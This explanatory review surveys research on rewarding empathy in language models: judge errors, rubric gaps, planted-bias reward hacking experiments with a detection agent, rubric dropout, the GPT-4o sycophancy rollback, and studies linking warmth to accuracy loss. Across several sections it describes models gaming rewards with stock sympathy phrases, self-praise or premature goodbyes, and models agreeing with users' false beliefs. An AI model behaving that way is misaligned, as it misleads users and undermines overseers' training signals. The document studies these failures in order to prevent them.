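| Treating the implied as stated | The reply about the housing benefit form, which never mentions the man's panic | "Ask a pharmacist first", which gives no sign of how sure the model is |
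| Accepting a loose match | "You must be devastated", to a daughter who is mostly relieved | "Everyone is different", which is about people and not about the model's confidence |

The loose matches are probably the most dangerous in training, because the policy can add them to almost any reply. The reply about the benefit form is a harder case. A strict panel would count the credit it received as a mistake, but the reply is good, and a judge trained to be stricter would push the policy to add a sentence of sympathy that the man may not want.

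One fix is to make the judge quote its evidence. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes judges giving high scores to replies that merely claim to be correct, and regrades those replies with a judge that must quote supporting text for criteria about content. This should help when a reply lacks a required fact. It helps much less with criteria about empathy, because the judge can quote a stock phrase such as "your feelings are completely valid" as evidence.

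### When the rubric leaves something out

A more accurate judge doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three-model panel compare answers from the original medical model and the one trained with the strong judge on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

| Quality, judged without the rubric | Original model | Trained model |
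|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular style. Criteria of this kind carried about 90% of the weight, while those for avoiding faults or being correct throughout carried under 9%. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Answers that met more of the criteria for containing something also made more false claims, mainly because they made more claims overall. The share of claims that were false hardly changed with how many of these criteria an answer met.

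Safety disclaimers improved more than any other type of criterion, from 26% met to 60%, but the panel's safety rating, given without the rubric, fell slightly. "Acknowledges the user's feelings" has the same flaw as "advises the user to consult a doctor", because a single stock sentence can satisfy it even if the sentence doesn't fit.

The judges without a rubric were still told to pay special attention to factual errors and to prefer a short accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes. Other instructions might have produced a smaller preference for the original model. The gap was smaller on HealthBench, where correctness and avoiding faults make up 22.5% of the rubric weight, with the overall rating falling only from 4.64 to 4.41. That fits the explanation, but the researchers didn't train a model on more balanced rubrics to test it, and they ran each training setup only once.

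Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find gaps in rubrics before training. In one of their examples, a rubric asks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. In their method, one language model writes a bad answer that satisfies every criterion, another confirms that the answer is bad, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. After up to seven rounds, scoring with the revised rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. This automates the check with handwritten replies like D. The method depends on a judge that can recognise bad answers, and misplaced sympathy is harder to recognise than a factual error about Paris.

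### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, a judge has many biases at once and nobody knows the true quality of each reply. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by adding one known bias to an otherwise ordinary judge:

R = (rubric score) + 0.5 × (1 if the reply has the chosen feature, otherwise 0)

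The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on health questions and on following instructions, rewarding a different feature with a bonus in each run. The bonus was worth as much as meeting half the rubric, which is scored from 0 to 1. They counted gaming as starting at the training step when the bonus was noticeably raising the average reward and the feature was common among high-scoring replies.

The table also gives an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any gaming. A ratio above 1 means replies with a good rubric score had the feature more often than other replies.

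| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Gaming began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | A polite or reassuring closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | A stock phrase such as "feel free" | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health | Praise for its own answer | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Particular words such as "empower" | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | A fixed three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Praise for its own answer | 478 | 0.53 |

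Within each task, the policy more quickly exploited features that more often accompanied good answers. The researchers suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers, which makes it common enough for the policy to discover the bonus. The policy never exploited the bias in two further runs, one with reassuring closings in instruction tasks and one with the three-part format in health, and the researchers think these features were too rare there. Six runs can't establish a general rule, but Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found a compatible result in mathematics in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. Their policy first exploited the flaw with the highest product of two rates, how often the policy produced the flaw and how often the judge accepted it.

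Reassuring closings became dominant fastest, which is a concern for rewards meant to encourage empathy. Chat models already write them often, and they are compatible with good medical advice. Training without any bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for reassuring closings, the score reached only 43.2, and with the bonus for self-praise, it fell to 36.1. The planted bonus was large, and when the researchers cut it from 0.5 to 0.3 for the stock phrase, gaming began at step 133 instead of 91. The experiment therefore measures how fast a policy finds a strong bias, but not how strongly real judges favour reassurance.

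Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training records for gaming. It has access to the replies and their total scores but not the separate bonus. By comparing early replies with late ones, it detected gaming in all six runs, with an average timing error of 20 steps. A simpler monitor that examined each sampled step on its own missed the gaming in all three health runs. A friendly closing, for example, looks harmless in one reply and becomes suspicious only when it appears in nearly all of them. The agent can't repair the reward, and the researchers tested it only on runs with a single planted bias.

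### Hiding part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make such shortcuts less reliable. At each training step, their method hides a random share of the criteria and calculates the reward from the rest:

R = Σ m·w·g / Σ m·w

Here m is 1 for a criterion that counts at this step and 0 for a hidden one. Every reply to a given prompt is scored on the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare the replies. The judge grades the whole rubric anyway, so the method requires no extra grading.

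They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' answers to medical and science questions they had not trained on. The table gives the results for the 8B model. The late average covers steps 400 to 600, and the last column gives the share of criteria in that period that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected.

| Subject | Criteria hidden | Best score from Claude | Late average from Claude | Wrongly accepted |
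|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with no criteria hidden and 16.4 points with half of them hidden. In medicine, hiding 60% of the criteria did worse than hiding none, probably because too little of the rubric was left. With the smallest model, hiding half the medical criteria brought no gain. Nearly all of these results come from single runs.

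The best scores are also close together. A designer who regularly checks the model with an independent judge and keeps the best version from an ordinary run would get 31.2% in medicine, more than the late average with dropout. Dropout adds little in that case, at least in medicine. It is more useful to someone who can't run the checks or doesn't know when to stop training.

Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method has a built-in limit. Over many steps, dropout adds noise but leaves each reply's average advantage roughly unchanged, apart from its overall scale. The noise is greatest for replies that owe their lead to one criterion, so a phrase that satisfies several criteria can keep earning reward. If two criteria both reward sympathy and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time. To address this, the researchers group criteria with similar wording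 and hide each group together, which raised the 8B model's late average by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

None of this adds a criterion missing from the rubric. The method also always keeps at least three criteria, so it would not change a reward made up of one score each for accuracy, transparency and empathy.

### Rubrics for empathy

The same kinds of mistakes seen in medicine and science probably occur with empathy, since the training algorithm and the judges are the same, but there is little basis for expecting the same percentages. A panel can usually settle whether an answer names three symptoms, but Kumar and colleagues found that experts often disagree about whether a reply shows understanding. A rubric for empathy may therefore be easier to game, and the gaming is harder to prove.

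Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, provide the closest evidence. Their method, CARE, writes a new rubric at every turn of a conversation, with criteria for understanding the person, responding to their feelings and helping them move forward. The reward is a weighted sum of the average scores in these three areas, with weights that change with the conversation. In one test on 166 pairs of replies, the rubrics scored the reply people preferred higher 59.4% of the time, scored the other reply higher 29.1% of the time, and tied on the rest. The policy was therefore training on a score that disagreed with people fairly often.

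Three independent judges then graded the trained model on EMPA, a test of empathy over whole conversations. It scored 95.8 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 83.5 with Gemini-2.5-Pro and 38.4 with GPT-5.5. A designer who used only DeepSeek-V4-Pro might have thought the problem nearly solved. But all three judges ranked the model above those trained with RLVER and PERM, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the scores. Fifteen annotators with backgrounds related to psychology, who didn't know which model wrote which reply, also preferred CARE's replies. They chose CARE's 51.5% of the time, RLVER's 24.6% and a third method's 23.9%.

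That is good evidence that CARE improved on the earlier methods, but it doesn't show how many of the credits given during training were false. Measuring that would require something like the Scale AI panel, checked against human marks on individual criteria. Experts could supply those marks in medicine, but for a criterion like "acknowledges the user's feelings", they would have to come from the users.

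## Whether training for warmth costs accuracy

In April 2025 OpenAI made users' judgements part of the reward for GPT-4o, and withdrew the resulting version within days. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The case matters for anyone who wants to reward empathy, but it doesn't settle whether warmth itself makes a model less accurate. Most of the evidence on this question comes from supervised fine-tuning, and the few reinforcement learning experiments have had mixed results.

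### The GPT-4o update

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward term based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Taken alone, each change had looked beneficial to OpenAI. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

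Results from tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI is less certain about the cause than about what happened. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI published no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs reward, so we can't tell whether that reward alone would have caused the problem.

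The explanation is at least arithmetically plausible. Suppose a reward has one term, and a designer adds a second, independent term with the same weight and spread. The first term's correlation with the advantage falls from 1 to 0.71. If the two terms conflict, with a correlation of −0.5, the first term's correlation with the advantage falls to 0.5.

### Hearts at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) came much closer to a controlled test of such a reward. Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for hearts. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies, and the update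 used the one with the highest score. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The safety score also fell, by a similar amount in both versions trained on hearts. People often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant chat, so the policy learned to end chats. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the one with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn even though the user was continuing the conversation.

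The heart predictor was good by the usual standard, as its average score across ten earlier models had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that users gave. A score can therefore predict people's reactions very well before training and still reward "Bye! Sending love!" once a policy is trained against it. The heart predictor was also poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

That last weakness makes a loss of accuracy likely, but the experiment didn't measure accuracy. The helpfulness score came from another reward model, trained on annotators' preferences, and its 16% drop could reflect missing detail or abrupt endings as much as false statements. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when helpfulness is already high (a gate), but left this for later work.

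### Five models trained to sound warmer

People give hearts and thumbs for many reasons, so neither case isolates the effect of warmth. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher changed the tone directly. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations, with instructions to make them warmer but keep the meaning and the facts. The rewrites used more expressions of empathy, informal wording, validation and words such as "we". The researchers then trained five models, ranging from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewrites through supervised fine-tuning, with no reward.

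They measured warmth with the GPT-2 score that later did very badly in Shi and colleagues' comparison of evaluators. But human raters also found the trained models warmer, so the training probably worked as intended.

The tests covered trivia, common misconceptions, medical exam questions and resistance to promoting conspiracy theories. The researchers also tested each question with an added sentence about the user or an added false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

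| Question | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| As written | 7.43 |
| With any of three emotions | 8.87 |
| With sadness | 11.9 |
| With admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| With a false belief | 11 |
| With a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task, so an extra 7.43 points is a large change. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the averages in the results. On unaltered questions, the average increase ranged from 4.9 points for trivia to 8.6 for medicine.

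In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down about everything asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The original model corrects them, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat. The warm reply resembles the earlier one that promised relief from antibiotics.

Ibrahim and colleagues then tried to rule out other causes:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and refused harmful requests about as often. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.
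- Warm replies were shorter, at 734 characters against 877. Adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99.
- Three of the models also learned from "cold" rewrites of the same conversations, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Their error rates changed by anything from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13.
- Instructing the original models to be warm, with no training, produced similar losses that were smaller and less consistent.

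The cold models are the most important check because they were trained on the same conversations in nearly the same way. If fine-tuning on this material always damaged a model, they should have got worse too. The GPT-4o comparison is weaker than the others because its cold training was unstable and the researchers lowered the learning rate, which may have left the cold version closer to the original. The open models had identical settings for both tones.

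### The same conversations with no change of tone

Shi and colleagues argue that the *Nature* study blames warmth for damage that mostly comes from the training data. Conversations with ChatGPT are long and varied, whereas the tests ask short factual questions, so a model that learns to imitate the conversations may get worse at the tests whatever its tone. To check this, they rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each of three versions:

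- The neutral version kept ChatGPT's original replies.
- The warm version used the *Nature* study's instructions for rewriting.
- The matched version varied the tone. Replies were direct for facts and mathematics, firm when the user was wrong, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for personal troubles.

This table averages their results over the three models.

| Test | Before training | Neutral | Warm | Matched |
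|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 68% | 55% | 60% | 62% |
| Belief honesty (MASK) | 50% | 46% | 55% | 70% |
| Empathy in counselling replies (CounselBench, 1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.16 | 4.26 | 3.28 |

Training on warm replies lowered scores on trivia, misconceptions and medicine by five to seven points, and training on neutral replies lowered them by about as much or slightly more. Only the warm replies made the models more empathetic. Matching the tone to the task helped most on belief honesty, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, for instance when someone asks for an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax.

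The averages combine very different results. Neutral training raised one model's honesty from 31% to 63% and lowered another's from 68% to 42%, so it is hard to say how this kind of training affects honesty in general.

A second experiment used 4,803 examples, mostly drawn from the same kinds of task as the tests. Warm replies now did little harm to accuracy on trivia, misconceptions or medicine, so the choice of data clearly matters. But belief honesty fell in all three models, from 50% to 27%, from 31% to 22% and from 68% to 55%. With matched tones, the figures were 42%, 51% and 62%. Using warmth everywhere therefore seems to reduce belief honesty, which is in tension with the paper's title, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. However, the experiment had no neutral version, so part of the fall could again come from the data.

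### What each control rules out

The cold control shows that training on these conversations doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate, but the neutral control shows that it can, even without added warmth. These results are compatible, and differences between the two studies could explain them.

One difference between the studies is model size. The *Nature* study trained cold versions only of models with 32 billion parameters or more, while Shi and colleagues trained only small models. The only model used in both studies was the 8-billion-parameter Llama. It was the one that lost general knowledge in the *Nature* study, which had no cold version of it. Small models may forget more, and Shi and colleagues also trained theirs on far more conversations.

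Neither control is quite neutral. A cold rewrite removes padding and hedging, which may help on questions with short answers. If so, the gap between warm and cold overstates the harm from warmth. Shi and colleagues' neutral replies were ChatGPT's own, unrewritten. If rewriting the warm replies also tidied their content, it could have hidden some of the harm from warmth. A better control would have the same model rewrite every reply in its ordinary tone.

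The studies also measured sycophancy differently. Ibrahim and colleagues added false beliefs to factual questions. Shi and colleagues mostly asked about politics, philosophy and research opinions, and counted how often the model avoided siding with the user. Before any training, their models avoided it only 4% to 6% of the time, so the scores could hardly fall further even if warmth made the models more sycophantic.

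Better evidence suggests that emotional messages don't reduce accuracy more in warm models than in others. Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to 1,664 questions and tested the models from the second experiment on them. The original Llama model's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering. The warm version's accuracy fell only from 53% to 49%. But its training had included medical reasoning, and the added sentences expressed feelings without suggesting a wrong answer.

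Experiments without any training avoid the dispute about data, and they suggest that warmth by itself can reduce accuracy. When Shi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%, though the test requires an exact match, so chatty phrasing may account for some of the drop. When they instructed it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, it scored 75%. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) reports a similar pattern when Gemini-2.5-Flash edited healthcare replies. As the requested empathy rose from ordinary to extreme, the edited replies nearly doubled in content and their factual precision fell by 13 points. The errors were in what the model added, since the edited replies kept the original facts just as well.

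So the studies conflict on the main cause of the losses in small models, but not on whether warmth can reduce accuracy. I think the *Nature* study is right that indiscriminate warmth carries a risk, and Shi and colleagues are right that the size of that risk can't be measured by comparison with the untrained model.

### What happens with a reward

Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm has this effect, and they suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together as a possible remedy. In an appendix, Shi and colleagues report one reinforcement learning experiment, which they call preliminary. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on emotional messages. The reward was the one Wang and colleagues designed for PERM, and the judge was GLM-4-9B-chat, a small open model. These are the results after 500 steps.

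| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy in counselling replies (1 to 5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| Trivia | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Belief honesty | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Not siding with the user's opinion | 0.036 | 0.031 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| School mathematics | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Programming | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Empathy rose, factual recall and belief honesty fell, and the other scores barely changed or improved slightly. The honesty test has only 125 questions, so a drop of 0.06 is seven or eight answers and could easily be chance. The drop in factual recall is more convincing, at about 30 of 500 trivia answers, but it still comes from a single run.

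As in PERM, the judge had no reference answers for checking accuracy. The experiment also didn't include a second copy of the model trained on the same messages with a reward unrelated to empathy, which is the control that Shi and colleagues rightly demand of the *Nature* study. Without it, we can't tell whether the empathy reward or the narrow training material caused the losses.

A much larger experiment had a happier result. Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *ResidencyRL*, trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with GRPO to consult with simulated patients, some of whom played down their symptoms or withheld facts. The main part of the reward was a weighted sum:

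R = 3 × (2/9 diagnosis + 3/9 management + 1/9 communication + 1/9 documentation + 1/9 history-taking + 1/9 style)

Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the full reward subtracts penalties for dangerous mistakes. Responding to emotions is one of three parts of the communication score. If the three parts count equally, an improvement in diagnosis raises the reward six times as much as an equal improvement in responding to emotions. The AI judge also had the correct diagnosis for each case, so it didn't have to rely on its own judgment of what was true.

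After training, the share of cases with a good diagnosis rose from 81% to 88% with the difficult patients. The score for responding to emotions rose from 2.63 to 3.06 out of 5. Clinicians who didn't know which agent was which preferred the trained one in 87.6% of 97 cases. So a reward can raise accuracy and a form of empathy in the same model. But the comparison is with the untrained model, not with one trained on the other reward terms alone, so it's unclear how much the empathy term helped or hurt. In medicine, empathy may also improve accuracy, since a patient who feels heard may reveal more.

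*Doctor-R1* (2025) uses a stricter rule for a similar task. After each turn, the policy earns a weighted sum of eight scores, one of them for empathy and clarity. If the turn breaks a requirement on safety, reasoning or medical accuracy, a large negative reward replaces the whole sum, so the turn earns no credit for empathy. A separate reward at the end depends on the diagnosis.

We have very little other evidence on rewards that combine empathy with checked accuracy, and these examples come from simulated medicine. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same prompts, some with the empathy term in the reward and some without, and then ask them factual questions from sad users who hold false beliefs. Neither Shi and colleagues' run nor the main comparison in *ResidencyRL* does this.

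### How preference training amplifies agreement

There is a theoretical reason to expect lower accuracy when the empathy score comes from people's preferences. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on a reward makes a model agree more with false beliefs. They start from the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty, which multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(R/β).

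Suppose a user states a false belief, and a share p of the reference model's replies agree with it while the rest correct it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(R/β) over the agreeing replies and m₀ the average over the correcting ones. Training then changes the share that agree by

p·(1 − p)·(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

The sign depends only on whether m₁ is larger than m₀. Suppose 30% of replies agree at first and agreeing earns 0.5 more reward than correcting. With β = 0.5, the share that agree rises to 54%. With β = 0.1, which lets the policy drift further, it rises to 98%. A model that seldom agrees at first is safer, but a low β can still make it agree often. Starting from 1%, the share rises to about 3% with β = 0.5 and 60% with β = 0.1.

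Gentle training favors replies that agree with the user if their average reward is higher than that of replies that correct the user. Strong training can favor agreement even when corrections score higher on average, if a few agreeing replies score very high.

A reward model trained on comparisons learns whether to favour agreement or correction from pairs in which one reply agrees with the user and the other corrects them. The Bradley–Terry formula works with log-odds, so a majority for agreement doesn't guarantee that the reward will favour it. Suppose raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, where the user's false belief is dangerous. Agreement wins 54% of the choices overall, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction. A strong preference for correction in the worst cases can therefore offset a mild preference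 for agreement in the rest.

Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many questions that included a false belief. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had another model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on questions where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. This tests selection, not training, but it supports the prediction about the direction in which sycophancy changes. It also means that preference rewards favour correction on most questions.

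The researchers suspect, but haven't tested, that the tilt is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, since people who hold a false belief are likely to prefer a reply that agrees with it. If they are right, a thumbs-up button is one of the worst sources for such a reward, which would fit OpenAI's account of GPT-4o.

### Penalising agreement or emotion

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

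λ = β·ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is smaller than m₀

In the example where agreeing earns 0.5 more, the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the advantage. The share of agreeing replies then stays at 30%, because the penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but doesn't remove what was already there. The researchers proved that the penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible, but didn't train a model with it. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman that reduced sycophancy by subtracting a score for agreement when selecting among replies. To apply the penalty, a designer needs to know which beliefs are false and to detect agreement reliably, even when a reply only implies it.

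Penalising agreement could also make a model stubborn. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that current models accept false claims from an expert or a textbook more often than from the user. It made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, so seeking approval can't be the whole explanation. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a reliable source, the figures were 27% and 98%, and half of the suggestions in this test were correct. The model that resisted users more also resisted reliable sources more. Preference training may still strengthen the tendency to accept what users say, but a designer who penalises it should also check that the model accepts corrections when it is wrong.

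Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, propose penalising emotional mirroring instead. They worry that a chatbot which reflects a teenager's anxiety back as justified will stop the teenager from learning to manage it. Their reward is

R = R_helpful − λ·max(0, sim(E(x), E(y)) − τ)

E uses a model trained on tweets to turn the user's message x and the reply y into lists of numbers that represent their sentiment. The similarity, sim, is at most 1. The suggested values are λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.3. With these, a reply with a similarity of 0.8 would lose 0.05, and no reply could lose more than 0.07. The penalty is zero below the threshold τ, so the policy gains no reward by going further and adopting the opposite mood.

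Jiao and colleagues describe these values as a theoretical baseline, and they propose an evaluation but don't report one. Even if the penalty worked as designed, it would probably miss its target, because matching someone's mood is different from agreeing with them. If someone writes in a panic, the reply "This must be terrifying" has a similar sentiment and could lose reward, although it makes no false claim. The reply that cheerfully promises relief from antibiotics would probably avoid the penalty, because its sentiment is very different from that of the anxious question. The penalty would need to separate supporting a person from endorsing what they believe, a distinction Anderson and colleagues draw, and comparing sentiment can't do that.

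Another part of the same proposal looks more promising. An AI judge would prefer replies that separate feelings from facts, for instance by asking a teenager what makes them think that everyone hates them. A classifier would also switch the model to a cooler manner when a user is very upset. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that such a model might respond insensitively to trauma or self-harm, and they want safety rules to override it in a crisis.

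People don't always need agreement to find a reply warm. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated replies that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. They found critical replies the least warm. Replies that validated the user but kept some balance and analysis generally seemed warmest, and more sycophancy didn't make them seem warmer, except in conversations about conflict in personal relationships, where the most sycophantic replies seemed even warmer. A reward for perceived warmth would therefore be most likely to encourage flattery in those conversations, where there is usually no known answer to check the reply against.
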